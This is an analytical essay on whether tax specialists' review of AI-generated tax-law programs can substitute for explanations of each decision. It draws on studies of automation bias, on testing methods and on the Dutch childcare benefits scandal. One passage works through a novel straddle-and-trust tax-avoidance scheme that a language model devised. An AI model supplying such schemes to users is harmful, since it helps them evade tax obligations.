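A reviewer usually starts from a result the program has already produced, and people tend to accept a computer's output when they should question it. This tendency, called automation bias, is well enough known that the EU's AI Act mentions it explicitly (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). All the evidence on it below comes from decisions made while handling individual cases.

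Some of the most worrying figures come from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Very experienced readers held up better, but their rate still dropped to 45.5%, from 82.3%.

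Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the system's. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so the experts gave up a correct judgment after seeing the AI estimate in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it made the resulting errors larger.

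People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice from a decision aid in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A tax specialist who rejected a model's correct answers would waste the programmers' time and might replace correct rules with wrong ones.

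In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarizing the experiment, adds that the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. Correcting the system helped where human oversight of the uncorrected one had not, which is an argument for making such corrections when a system is built.

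Professionals may do better in their normal jobs than in experiments like these. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers, who earn more by working fast, on subjects they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all gave experts tasks that suited their work. Where experts doing realistic tasks did show automation bias, the evidence was much weaker.

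In interviews for *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow also found that public officials mostly combined an algorithm's output with their own judgment, while some ignored it and few simply deferred to it. But people may not notice or admit that they defer, so interviews can easily understate how often it happens.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to build-time review. A specialist who reads a rule before release usually has more time than a radiologist and can look up the statute. But they also see a finished line of code with a confidently worded comment beside it. Most such lines are correct, and after reading two hundred of them, it takes discipline to check the next one against the law.

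### Acting on it

A reviewer who notices an error can still fail to get it fixed. In one of the bankruptcy teams, the law student saw that the tool skipped a question about repaying educational benefits and said so. The computer scientist replied that any problem must be in the outline of questions, which he was following. The law student couldn't explain the needed change in terms of the outline, and the team left the tool as it was. In another team, an error appeared during testing, and the computer scientist reran the program with slightly different answers. The error didn't recur, and the law student accepted that everything worked.

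A lawyer might have caught such errors during testing, but in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in it. One student offered no help, saying with a laugh that their partner didn't seem to need it.

Small obstacles can stop people from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. Direct File's experts faced a small obstacle of this kind, because their small updates had to wait in a queue for an engineer. Robodebt was an extreme case, in which officials bypassed the lawyers who had identified the error in advance.

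The law students in the bankruptcy study showed good judgment about how far to trust their tools. Escher and colleagues asked all the participants whether court clerks without legal training could use the tools to decide cases. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said yes, and none of the six law students did. A veto by the law students would have kept five faulty tools out of the courts, even though the students had not identified the faults. But four of the six were willing to put their tools on a website that gives legal advice to the public.

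A weak review can do harm if it persuades people to trust a bad system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He argues that the policies also create a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt faulty algorithms and blame the person overseeing them when something goes wrong.

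Green accepts that people sometimes catch errors, and cites *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. But he argues that a policy can't count on this. He would replace reliance on individual overseers with oversight of the agency itself, which would have to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed oversight works.

His definition of human oversight covers only a person's judgment on a single decision, so his critique doesn't apply directly to specialists who check a program before release. But his demand for evidence is just as reasonable for their work. A government that announces that tax lawyers have checked its software should be able to say how many errors such lawyers usually find.

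### Conditions under which review finds more

Placing the code beside the statute, as Catala does, would have helped specialists notice that the overseas exception was missing from the model of French benefits. Nothing in a separate Python file marks the gap, but a Catala document would show the text of article L755-12 with no code under it.

Test cases at the edges of a rule help specialists who can't read code. A case in which a debtor owed child support and a student loan would have quickly exposed many of the faulty bankruptcy tools, and any of the law students could have invented it. For the rule on selling a home, useful cases would include a seller with exactly 730 days of residence, one with 729, and a couple in which only one spouse has completed two years. Writing the cases and their answers before running the program prevents its output from influencing them.

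A second reader should work separately at first. If two reviewers each find 60% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they overlook 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Their overlap also gives an estimate of what remains. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two readers have found 16 different errors between them, so about four are probably still there. The estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same things, which is likely when they have the same training. The readers then need to argue about their differences. In the bankruptcy study, only one team without a law student got the debts right, and it did so after one partner looked up the provision and persuaded the other to abandon a mistaken reading. In pairs that divided up the legal research, each partner accepted what the other reported.

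Planted errors measure the reviewer directly. The team puts known mistakes into a copy of the program and counts how many the specialist finds:

estimated real errors = real errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

If a specialist finds 12 of 20 planted errors and 9 real ones, the estimated total of real errors is 9 × 20/12 = 15, which leaves about six to find. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. A reversed "greater than" sign is fairly easy to spot, so some of the planted errors should be harder ones, such as an omitted exception or a plausible but wrong definition of income.

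The reviewer also needs enough time and the power to refuse approval. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that time pressure and complex tasks may lead people to rely too much on a computer, and that having to answer to others for their decisions makes automation bias less common. For a tax program, this suggests that specialists should sign off on named provisions rather than the whole program, and that programmers should have to answer each objection in writing before release. It also suggests finishing the code well before the filing season, because a specialist who receives thousands of lines just before launch can do little except refuse to sign.

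## Whether automated checks can take the specialists' place

It is expensive to have specialists work separately, argue over their differences and sign off on each provision. Step 4 of the argument for requiring this is that nothing cheaper works as well. That claim is much harder to believe now that language models no longer write poor tax code.

### What specialists cost

Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected 36 known American tax-avoidance schemes to test language models, and stopped at 36 because tax lawyers are scarce and in demand. Many charge more than $1,000 an hour, and each scheme took at least nine hours to write out and verify. At $1,000 an hour, all 36 would cost at least $324,000.

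Direct File seems to show the same thing on a larger scale, but it cost more than the $16 million that Han and colleagues say it took to build. They cite *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026) by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general that audits the IRS. The $16.2 million in that report is what the IRS reported spending on Direct File in fiscal year 2025 through the end of May. The estimate for the whole year had been $61.2 million. The IRS had already reported $24.6 million for developing and operating the pilot, according to Accounting Today's *IRS underreported costs of Direct File*, and TIGTA estimates that this left out another $8.8 million. Together, these come to almost $50 million, not counting the support that other parts of the IRS gave in 2025.

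Congress paid for a study in 2022, the IRS delivered it in May 2023, and a pilot opened in 12 states for the 2024 filing season. The service covered 25 states in 2025. The IRS stopped development in mid-March of that year, and the Treasury announced the suspension in October.

None of these figures shows what the specialists cost. The reported spending for 2025 consists of $3.5 million for customer service and $12.7 million for technology and product. The IRS's own lawyers would fall under corporate costs, which appear as zero because the IRS doesn't track them by program.

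A high hourly rate also matters less when many people use the result. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025) reports that Direct File cost $138 per accepted return in 2025. Direct File's former deputy head, Merici Vinton, argues that more users would have reduced the cost per person. Suppose specialists spend 10,000 hours on a program at $1,000 an hour. The $10 million total is about $33 for each of the roughly 300,000 people who submitted a return through Direct File in 2025, or 14 cents for each of the 72 million Americans who used tax software in 2020. Cost is therefore a weak objection for the maker of TurboTax, though it remains a serious one for a small firm or a research team.

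Some checks don't need a lawyer each time. The IRS automatically checks every electronic return against a set of rules and rejects it if, for example, a form is missing or an amount exceeds its maximum. It rejected 12% of Direct File submissions in 2025, down from 27% in the pilot. TIGTA identified 41 of these rules that Direct File could have applied before sending a return, which would have spared 2,037 taxpayers a rejection. A programmer only has to copy such rules into the software once.

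### A program that repairs itself cell by cell

Law and Order, the system built by Han and colleagues, is the best evidence that machines can do much more than this. It runs its generated program on completed returns, compares every cell with the return, and has a language model rewrite the function for any cell that doesn't match. For each repair, the model receives the form's instruction, the faulty code and a description of the mismatch, and it must not change the other functions. This repeats until every cell matches on every return, or for at most 20 rounds.

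Comparing cells is better than comparing final results because the calculations are long. Across the 26 forms, some cells depend on a chain of 30 earlier steps, and a wrong refund doesn't show which step failed. A single bad cell can also make many returns wrong. The program that GPT-5.5 wrote for 2024 had a mistake in the refund line, so it failed on every return that ended in a refund.

The returns used for repair came from OpenTaxSolver, with at most two for each form. The researchers then froze the program and tested it on 51 other returns that certified public accountants wrote for TaxCalcBench, a public collection. They counted a return as correct only if every cell matched.

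| Method | GPT-6, tax year 2025 | GPT-6, tax year 2024 | Claude Opus 5.5, 2025 | GPT-5.5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates the return directly | 38% | – | 40% | – |
| The same, with web search | 66% | – | 64% | – |
| Model writes code in one pass | 95% | 100% | 52.5% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary self-debugging | 100% | 86.3% | 95% | 37.5% |
| Law and Order | 100% | 100% | 85% | 95% |

The best language model got a third of the returns wrong when it calculated them itself, but the code it wrote got nearly all of them right on the first attempt. The cell-by-cell repair made a huge difference to GPT-5.5 but only a small one to GPT-6, which needed little help.

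Ordinary self-debugging did as well as Law and Order with GPT-6 for 2025, and better with Claude Opus 5.5. In self-debugging, the model revises its program using the program's results, but with no information about which cell to fix. It can therefore damage code that already worked, so a developer can't assume that another round of automatic correction will improve a program. For 2024, GPT-6's first version was perfect, but the self-debugged version failed on about one return in seven. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 92.2% to 76.5% after self-debugging.

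The comparison with direct calculation is also slightly inexact. The percentages for 2024 are consistent with 51 returns, those for the 2025 programs with 40, and those for direct calculation with 50. If those are the sample sizes, the 66% and the 100% don't cover quite the same returns, and GPT-6's improvement from 95% to 100% comes from two returns. One of the printed repair prompts also mentions TaxCalcBench by name, in a hint about when the reference code rounds to whole dollars. The hint reveals no answers, but it means the repair stage wasn't completely independent of the test.

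Even a perfect score on 51 returns leaves room for errors. A program that gets one return in a hundred wrong has this chance of passing them all:

0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.60

An error rate of one in a hundred would mean 720,000 wrong returns among 72 million users. That is still very good by human standards, since 17 of 19 paid preparers got the refund wrong in the undercover visits.

The returns also miss parts of the program. A branch is one of the paths the program can take at a fork, such as the path for married people who file separately. The repair returns reached over 93% of the cells but only 44% of the branches, and the test returns reached about 73% of the branches. More returns would reach the remaining branches, and a computer can help generate them.

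But full coverage would not have exposed this system's mistake in the 2025 cap on deducting state and local taxes. Coverage counts only the paths that exist in a program, and this program lacks the step that adds back excluded foreign earnings. A test set could run every line of the code without including anyone with foreign earnings.

The same paper prints code for another 2025 form, Schedule 1-A, which covers deductions for tips, overtime and some interest. That code adds the excluded amounts correctly. Schedule 1-A has a printed line for each of them, whereas Schedule A leaves the same addition to a worksheet in the instructions. This difference may not be the whole explanation, because the paper doesn't name the model that wrote the faulty code. But it fits the method, which follows the form's cells and is most reliable when the form's drafters have turned each legal condition into a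 cell.

Step 4 is therefore false for calculations that a form spells out. Computers compare thousands of cells with completed returns faster and more consistently than lawyers do, so having lawyers check the arithmetic would waste their time.

### Checking how a result should change

Law and Order needs completed returns, and somebody has to know the right answers to fill them in. Metamorphic testing needs fewer right answers, because it checks how a result should change when the facts change. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues explain it with the larger standard deduction that US law gives blind people. A tester may not know what a particular blind taxpayer owes, but she should not owe more than a sighted person who is otherwise identical:

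tax(blind) ≤ tax(sighted)

A program that breaks this rule contains a mistake. The researchers compare the idea to precedent, which requires courts to treat similar cases alike.

Even such a simple rule has to be written carefully. The paper states it correctly in words, but its formula requires the blind person to owe strictly less. If both people earn very little, neither owes anything, and a check using the formula would report an error in a correct program.

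In earlier work, Tizpaz-Niari and others extracted rules of this kind from tax documents by hand. They showed that OpenTaxSolver, a working tax program, had misapplied the eligibility conditions for the earned income tax credit. A human expert did not have to calculate anyone's correct credit to expose the error.

Comparing two people at a time misses some errors, though. A program that wrongly charges a flat 12% on all income still taxes higher incomes more, so a test that only requires this will pass it. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore compare rates of change. In 2021 the 12% bracket for a single person ended at $40,525, and the next rate was 22%. A correct program gives these results for incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000:

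R₁ = [tax(40,525) − tax(35,000)] / 5,525 = 12%

R₂ = [tax(48,000) − tax(35,000)] / 13,000 = 17.75%

The test requires R₂ to be greater than R₁. The program with a flat rate fails because it gives 12% both times.

But the test also passes a program that makes a worse mistake, applying a person's highest tax rate to their entire income. It charges $4,200 on $35,000 and $10,560 on $48,000, so R₂ is 49%, well above R₁. A further test that no rate of change may exceed 22% would catch this, but a person or a program has to devise that test first.

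Other tests check that a result changes in proportion within a band, or stops changing once it reaches a limit. For example, an American education credit should rise by a dollar for each dollar of the first $2,000 in expenses, by 25 cents for each dollar of the next $2,000, and then stay at $2,500.

The researchers had a language model generate such tests and pass any failures to the models that wrote the code. For the hardest of six tasks, which concerned taxes and penalties on retirement payouts, they had each system write the program ten times and looked at the worst attempt.

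| Share of test cases that the worst of ten programs passed | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metamorphic tests | 45% | 72% | 78% |
| Pairs of taxpayers | 55% | 83% | 86% |
| Rates of change | 69% | 88% | 93% |

The tests helped all three models, but the models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. The tests increased the amount of text the models processed about fourfold, which still costs little compared with an hour of a lawyer's time. The researchers judged the programs against their own hand-written code for 2021, which they acknowledge may contain errors, and they don't guarantee that three kinds of test will cover everything.

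A metamorphic test would have caught the faulty deduction cap. Suppose one filer has $580,000 of adjusted gross income, and another has $480,000 plus $100,000 of excluded foreign earnings. Their modified incomes are the same, so their caps should be too, but the faulty code gives the first a cap of $16,000 and the second $40,000. Writing this test requires knowing that the law adds the excluded earnings back. A tax specialist could write it, and so could a language model that reads the instructions properly. A model that left the worksheet out of the code might well leave it out of the test too.

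### A program that declines to answer

An automated system could also handle the easy cases and send the rest to a person. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tried this on 100 invented taxpayers and nine sections of the US tax code. A language model translates the law and the facts into Prolog, a language for logical rules, and a separate engine calculates the tax. The system returns no answer if the code fails to produce a usable result or takes longer than ten seconds. A stricter version also returns no answer if two independent attempts produce different results.

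The researchers put a price on every outcome:

- If the system's figure is too high, the cost is the full overpayment.
- If the figure is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the correct tax, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- If the system declines, the cost is $270, the average amount an American spends on filing.
- Anything else costs nothing.

If a model calculates a tax of $24,000 for someone who owes $20,000, that person loses $4,000. If it calculates $12,000, the penalty is $1,600, and if it calculates $16,000, there is no penalty. The average of these costs over all the cases is the lowest fee a firm could charge and still cover its customers' losses, not counting the cost of running the models.

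| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Break-even fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone to an expert | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| GPT-5 answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| o3 translates the law and the facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5 translates the facts; people have coded the law | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| The same, but two attempts must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1: a direct answer must match one that uses the hand-coded law | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

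GPT-5's direct answers were right three times out of four, but using them cost more than sending everyone to an expert. The cheapest system, at $15.78, used rules that people had translated by hand, along with hand-coded examples of similar cases. That figure does not include the cost of the manual work.

Most of this fee pays for human help. Five cases at $270 each add $13.50 to the average, and the nine wrong answers add only $2.28. Requiring two attempts to agree removed three wrong answers but doubled the number of cases sent to the expert. Those three errors had cost nothing under the formula, so removing them saved no money, and the fee almost doubled.

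Such a price suits a firm that insures its customers, but it measures legal accuracy poorly. The faulty deduction cap makes the expatriate's tax come out $8,400 too low. Someone with that income owes well over $84,000, so the shortfall is below 10% and the formula prices the mistake at zero. The formula also leaves out the revenue the government loses. And $270 is probably too little for the cases that are hardest for a computer, since it buys about 16 minutes of a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour.

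Unclear law also doesn't cause the system to decline a case. Jurayj and colleagues used statutes that earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguity. If a real provision had two defensible readings, both attempts might adopt the same one and agree, and the expert would then never see the case.

### Statutes and case law

Han and colleagues chose forms for good reasons. Forms and their instructions address ordinary taxpayers, the IRS consolidates them every year, and they need much less interpretation than a statute. A program can also compare a form's cells with a completed return. The rules in a statute are spread over cross-references and amendments, and without cells to follow, whoever codes them has to decide what the intermediate steps are.

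French law gives an idea of how much harder this is. Lorenzo and colleagues collected 591 provisions on taxes, benefits and inheritance that lawyers and programmers had translated into Catala, a programming language that follows the structure of legislation. They used 416 to train or guide language models and kept 89 for the final test. GPT-4.1 had probably never seen Catala, and without examples only 2% of its translations had valid syntax. With 16 examples, this rose to 89%. The best of the smaller models they trained on the collection reached 93%.

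Valid syntax only means that the code follows the grammar of the language. The other scores measured how closely the code resembled the human translation, which is a doubtful guide to whether the two would calculate the same amount. A model that wrote "up to and including April 30" lost points because the human version used "before May 1". The researchers had few tests that ran the code, and left such testing for later work. The models also received the names of the legal concepts and data types that people had defined for each provision, so some of the interpretation was already done.

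The errors were the kind a lawyer would worry about. In one French provision, the model left out an exception introduced by "sauf s'il s'agit" ("except in the case of") and added a starting date that appeared nowhere in the text. Lorenzo and colleagues don't claim the code is usable as it stands, but they believe it could save time for a lawyer and a programmer who work together. Their models are well behind today's best. GPT-6's results on forms suggest that a repeat of the experiment would go much better, though it would still need a way to establish which translations were legally right.

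Language models have already done creative work with statutes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether two models could invent tax strategies by giving them the legal texts, background facts and goals behind each of the 36 known schemes, but not the schemes themselves. One strategy from o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, in which several people invest together, and a straddle, a pair of investments in which one gains whatever the other loses.

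Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one side of the straddle has lost $100,000 while the other has gained $100,000. The fund sells the losing side, and $90,000 of the loss goes to the taxpayer. The other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same tax year the fund sells the winning side, and only $10,000 of the gain goes to the taxpayer. The taxpayer now has a net loss of $80,000 to deduct, although the fund has lost nothing. Because both sales fall in the same year, the strategy avoids the restrictions that Congress placed on straddles.

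A tax specialist had to establish that the apparently new strategy worked and was in fact new. The specialist graded all 72 strategies from the two models and gave full marks to 11 of o1-preview's 36 and 7 of Claude 3.5's 36. The researchers then searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources for earlier descriptions of the apparently new strategy and found none.

The researchers also asked later models to grade the strategies. For the three strongest models, the correlation with the specialist's grades was only 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Claude 4 graded half the strategies higher than the specialist did. The researchers also altered each of the 36 known schemes so that it would certainly fail, and the same three models still called between 12 and 20 of them viable. Models from 2025 were thus poor at rejecting bad strategies. Newer ones may do better, but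 a tax authority would want to see them tested on this before letting them decide which loopholes to close.

### The people behind the forms

Supporters of specialists can reply that Law and Order still depended on people for the material it translated and compared. IRS lawyers and officials worked out what the statute requires and wrote the forms and instructions. Accountants wrote the test returns. The repair returns came from OpenTaxSolver, whose code people wrote by hand.

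This is true, but it doesn't support requiring specialists to review each program. The people who wrote the forms and returns never saw the generated rules and could not have stopped their release. The point also favors automation, because the IRS has to write its forms anyway and every software firm can use them. If two completed returns per form are enough to guide the repairs, 26 forms need only 52 returns.

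The reply does show that savings are likely to disappear where no tax form covers the question. A developer coding a statute before the tax authority has published a form can't borrow the authority's interpretation. A developer building a loophole finder can't either, since no form has a line for schemes that nobody has thought of. Both have to pay for legal work that the IRS did for Law and Order without charge.

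Relying on the same people also spreads their mistakes, because a test return based on a faulty form will make the fault look correct. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) surveys earlier tests of coded law and finds that they took their correct answers from the administration's own code, another calculator, encodings by experts, or a single official outcome. None of the tests compared the code with independent records of real outcomes across different versions of the law. For American tax software, audit results or court judgments could serve as such records, though only a small and unusual share of returns reaches court.

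### When two checks disagree

A developer with two programs for the same rule can have a computer look for facts on which the programs give different results. Han and colleagues did this for 50 randomly chosen cells, comparing code by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference code. For each cell, an AI system tried to prove that the two versions agree on every possible input or find an input on which they disagree. It proved agreement for 43 cells and found a counterexample for each of the other seven.

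A counterexample shows that the two versions disagree, but not which one is wrong. The researchers inspected all seven counterexamples themselves and traced six to errors in the model's code and one to an error in the reference code. The reference code gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions specify $200,000. A rule that always treated the reference code as correct would have put this error into the generated program.

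Who should settle such a disagreement depends on its cause. In one cell of the Virginia form, Claude's code looked for the label "SpouseDOB", but the label in the input file was "SpouseDOB:" with a colon. The program never found the spouse's date of birth, so it denied an exemption to a couple whose older partner was born in 1956. A programmer can fix that without knowing any tax law. The disagreement over widowed taxpayers can be settled by reading the instructions carefully, which a good language model could probably do.

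Settling a disagreement between the instructions and another source takes a tax specialist. For married people who file separately, the IRS worksheet and Thomson Reuters apply the steps of the 2025 deduction cap in different orders. Two programs could each follow a different source perfectly, and only a person who knows that IRS instructions lack the force of law will go back to the statute. Even the statute didn't settle the mortgage rule on which the Tax Court and the IRS disagreed. A specialist could at least report that both amounts were defensible, so that the program could show them to the user, whereas a majority vote among ten programs would have hidden the dispute.

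Automated comparison can greatly reduce specialists' work. The survey in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* lists a 2026 project by Vernie and Grabmair in which a solver finds disagreements between language models' translations of EU provisions, and experts review them. If the share of disagreements in Han and colleagues' sample held for all 1,019 cells that their system generated, a reviewer would have about 140 disagreements to examine instead of every cell, and fewer with a better model.

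A specialist who looks only at disagreements will miss the errors that all the programs share. Two programs that both used plain adjusted gross income for the deduction cap would agree on every taxpayer. The TaxSlayer Pro help page, written for professionals, describes the threshold in the same wrong way. The specialist should also read a sample of the rules the programs agree on, starting with definitions that refer to other sections of the law.

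## Whether a specialist's check can make up for a missing explanation

A model can pass every automated comparison and every review by specialists, and a taxpayer who gets a bill from it may still not know why she owes the money. Step 5 of the argument is that the checking makes up for this, but whether it does depends on what people wanted the explanation for.

### What people use an explanation for

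| Purpose of an explanation | What a specialist's check contributes |
|---|---|
| Finding errors | Supplies this for errors in the rules, but not for mistakes about a taxpayer's facts |
| Giving a taxpayer grounds to object | Leaves this untouched |
| Letting a court review the decision | Helps if the specialists recorded how they read the law |
| Assigning responsibility | Helps if named people approved named provisions |
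| Earning trust | Helps if people can find out what the specialists checked |

A specialist's check is often better than an explanation for finding errors in the rules. Specialists can review the rules before anyone gets a bill, and they know what the rules should be. Taxpayers usually don't, so even a perfect trace of how the model applied a wrong rule may not help them spot the error.

An objection, however, has to name what is wrong. The company that had held 12% of its subsidiary for 20 months can argue about the holding period only if it knows that the period was the problem. Being told that three tax lawyers approved the program doesn't give it that information. Daly, in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration*, argues that the rule of law requires officials to give reasons for their decisions, because without reasons people cannot in practice challenge them.

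Kuźniacki and Hadwick (2023), in *(Non)Natural Born Killers of XAI in Tax Law*, quote a 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the automated screening of airline passengers. The court warned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged someone, that person may lose the right to an effective judicial remedy. Specialists can help a judge by writing down the reading of the law they chose and the sources for and against it, as Catala's developers do. If they only sign the result, the judge must either trust them or start again from the statute.

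Automation can also make it unclear whether anyone made a decision. *Balancing innovation and integrity* (Guglyuvatyy, 2025) describes the 2018 Australian case *Pintarich*, in which the tax office's automated system issued a letter stating a tax outcome and an officer later maintained that the letter was not a decision. The Full Federal Court ruled that the office had made no binding decision. A specialist's responsibility for a provision they sign off does not extend to such a letter, so someone else still has to answer for it.

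Kuźniacki and Hadwick expect better explanations to increase trust and reduce disputes. They give no figures, and explanations could also cause disputes by showing people what they can contest. Many taxpayers would probably trust the program more if they heard that a competent person had examined it, but they can't tell whether that trust is deserved unless the tax authority publishes what the specialists examined.

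### Three imaginary models

Suppose a tax authority has an opaque model that specialists have certified and that is always right. The company with the dividend learns that it owes tax. The lack of an explanation seems to matter little, since there are no errors to catch and the company has no good objection to make. The company can even plan ahead if the authority lets it rerun the model with different facts. If it enters 24 months instead of 20 and the result is an exemption, it knows how long to hold the shares next time.

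But the company doesn't know that it has no good objection. A taxpayer can't tell a model that is always right from one that is usually right, and neither can the authority unless somebody has worked out the answers in another way. Calling a model "always right" also assumes that there is a single right answer. Under the disputed mortgage rule, the homeowner had good reason to want to know that somebody had chosen between two readings. Where applying the law is a matter of counting months, little is lost without an explanation.

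Suppose a model explains its decisions fully but applies the wrong rule, refusing the exemption to companies that complete their two years after the dividend. The letter sets out the provision, the dates and the arithmetic. If 500 companies get such a letter and one in fifty has an adviser who knows the case law, ten will object and 490 will pay tax they don't owe. A specialist who compared the rule with the law before release could have prevented all 500 wrong refusals. But if the specialist missed the error, the ten objections may be the only way the authority learns of it, and there would probably have been fewer without the explanation.

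In the third case, specialists have certified an opaque model that is wrong about one taxpayer in 10,000. A widow sells the house she shared with her husband at a gain of $420,000. She qualifies for the $500,000 limit for recently widowed sellers, so she owes nothing. But the model has the wrong year for his death, so it applies the $250,000 limit and taxes her on $170,000, which costs her $25,500 at a rate of 15%. When she asks why, the authority replies only that specialists approved the model.

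The reply is true, and it is decent evidence against her. Someone who knew nothing else about the case should think she is very probably wrong. But it is evidence about the program, and she asked about her own bill. The better the specialists have done their work, the less reason an official has to take her complaint seriously. A line giving the date of death would have let her correct the mistake in a minute. The specialists could not have caught it before release, because they never saw her file.

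Step 5 is therefore wrong as a general claim. A specialist's check can replace an explanation for finding bad rules, and it finds them earlier and for more people, but somebody who has to contest a particular result still needs the explanation.

### Reviewing a model that nobody can read

Specialists have trouble even finding bad rules in an opaque model because they can't see the rules. Like anyone else, they can enter facts and look at results, but they have no code to compare with the statute. The proposal would require specialists in the cases where they have the least information to check.

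Guglyuvatyy argues that officials who review individual decisions can protect taxpayers only if they can interpret a model's output and overrule it, and that opacity limits their ability to do either. The Australian Taxation Office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024. It formally keeps a human involved in decisions that go against taxpayers but, according to Guglyuvatyy, has acknowledged that its staff are becoming less able to explain what the models produce.

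The best-known example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority, which pays these benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a computer system selected applications for civil servants to review but gave them no information about why. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer.

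Official documents confirm this account of the reviewers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, concluded in July 2020 that the staff handling a case could not see which indicators had produced its score. It quotes a written statement in which the tax authority acknowledged that these employees did not know why the system had selected a case. A letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), adds that they did not know the score either.

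The system gave each new application a risk score from 0 to 1 and did not model the law. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and compared each new application with them on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare. A separate program contained the legal rules for calculating benefits. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores each month, and payment of a new benefit could wait several months in the meantime.

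These reviewers could consult the law and ask for the facts, and the ministry's letter describes them as testing each application against the legal requirements. They didn't need the score for that, and not knowing it may have helped, because people readily accept a computer's output. But they could not judge the system itself. Until October 2018, it used whether an applicant for childcare benefit had Dutch citizenship, which the data protection authority found to be discriminatory. An employee who noticed many foreign parents among the selected cases could not know whether citizenship was the reason, and could not tell a parent why their application had been selected.

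Finding the pattern did not require examining how the model worked, however. An analysis of the 1,000 highest scores, presented to an advisory committee in late 2019, showed that applicants without Dutch citizenship, without a partner, or with a family income under €20,000 were overrepresented. The ministry concedes that the benefits office had not thought enough about the output as a whole before then.

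Much of the harm would also have occurred even if every score had been explained. The benefits office applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could greatly affect a family's entitlement. If the office failed to record a parent's documents properly, it could wrongly reduce the benefit. The reviewed applications then became training examples for the system, so the reviewers' mistakes could lead it to select similar families.

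The office stopped using this system in November 2019, but questions about Dutch tax algorithms have continued. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that the regulator has questioned the legality of algorithms that the tax authority uses for tasks such as checking returns. The tax authority considers that conclusion exaggerated.

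A specialist reviewing a single result from a tax-law model is better placed than the Dutch staff were to judge the computer's work, because the specialist can calculate the tax from the statute. The objection is much stronger when specialists have to certify an opaque model for all the cases they haven't calculated.

### Ways around the problem

The simplest answer is to choose a readable model from the start. Kuźniacki and Hadwick advise tax authorities to use models that a person can explain, or to make their decisions without statistics. For calculating tax, a readable model may be just as accurate, judging by the programs that Han and colleagues generated. Loophole finders are a harder case, because a learned rule may reveal a scheme that nobody thought to code. But a lawyer can treat such a rule as a lead and analyze the scheme from the statutes, so no taxpayer has to pay merely because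 a program found a pattern.

Wolters Kluwer's *How constitutional principles pave the way to eXplainable AI in tax law* points out that people affected by a model may be unable to follow it even when its workings are visible. The code of the French income tax program would not help most French taxpayers, but it would help a specialist more than an opaque model would. An authority that can choose a readable model therefore has little reason to spend its specialists' time on an opaque one.

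The specialists could also write the legal justification themselves, but the order in which they work then matters a great deal. A specialist who calculates the tax before seeing the model's result has real reasons for the answer, and the model serves as a second opinion. One who sees the result first may only be looking for reasons to support it. In a doubtful case, a good lawyer can write a respectable justification for either answer, as the mortgage rule shows. A justification written to support the model's result could be clear and still fail the requirement of Kuźniacki and colleagues that the stated reasons be the real ones. An authority could test whether its specialists write such justifications by occasionally giving them a wrong result and seeing whether they justify it.

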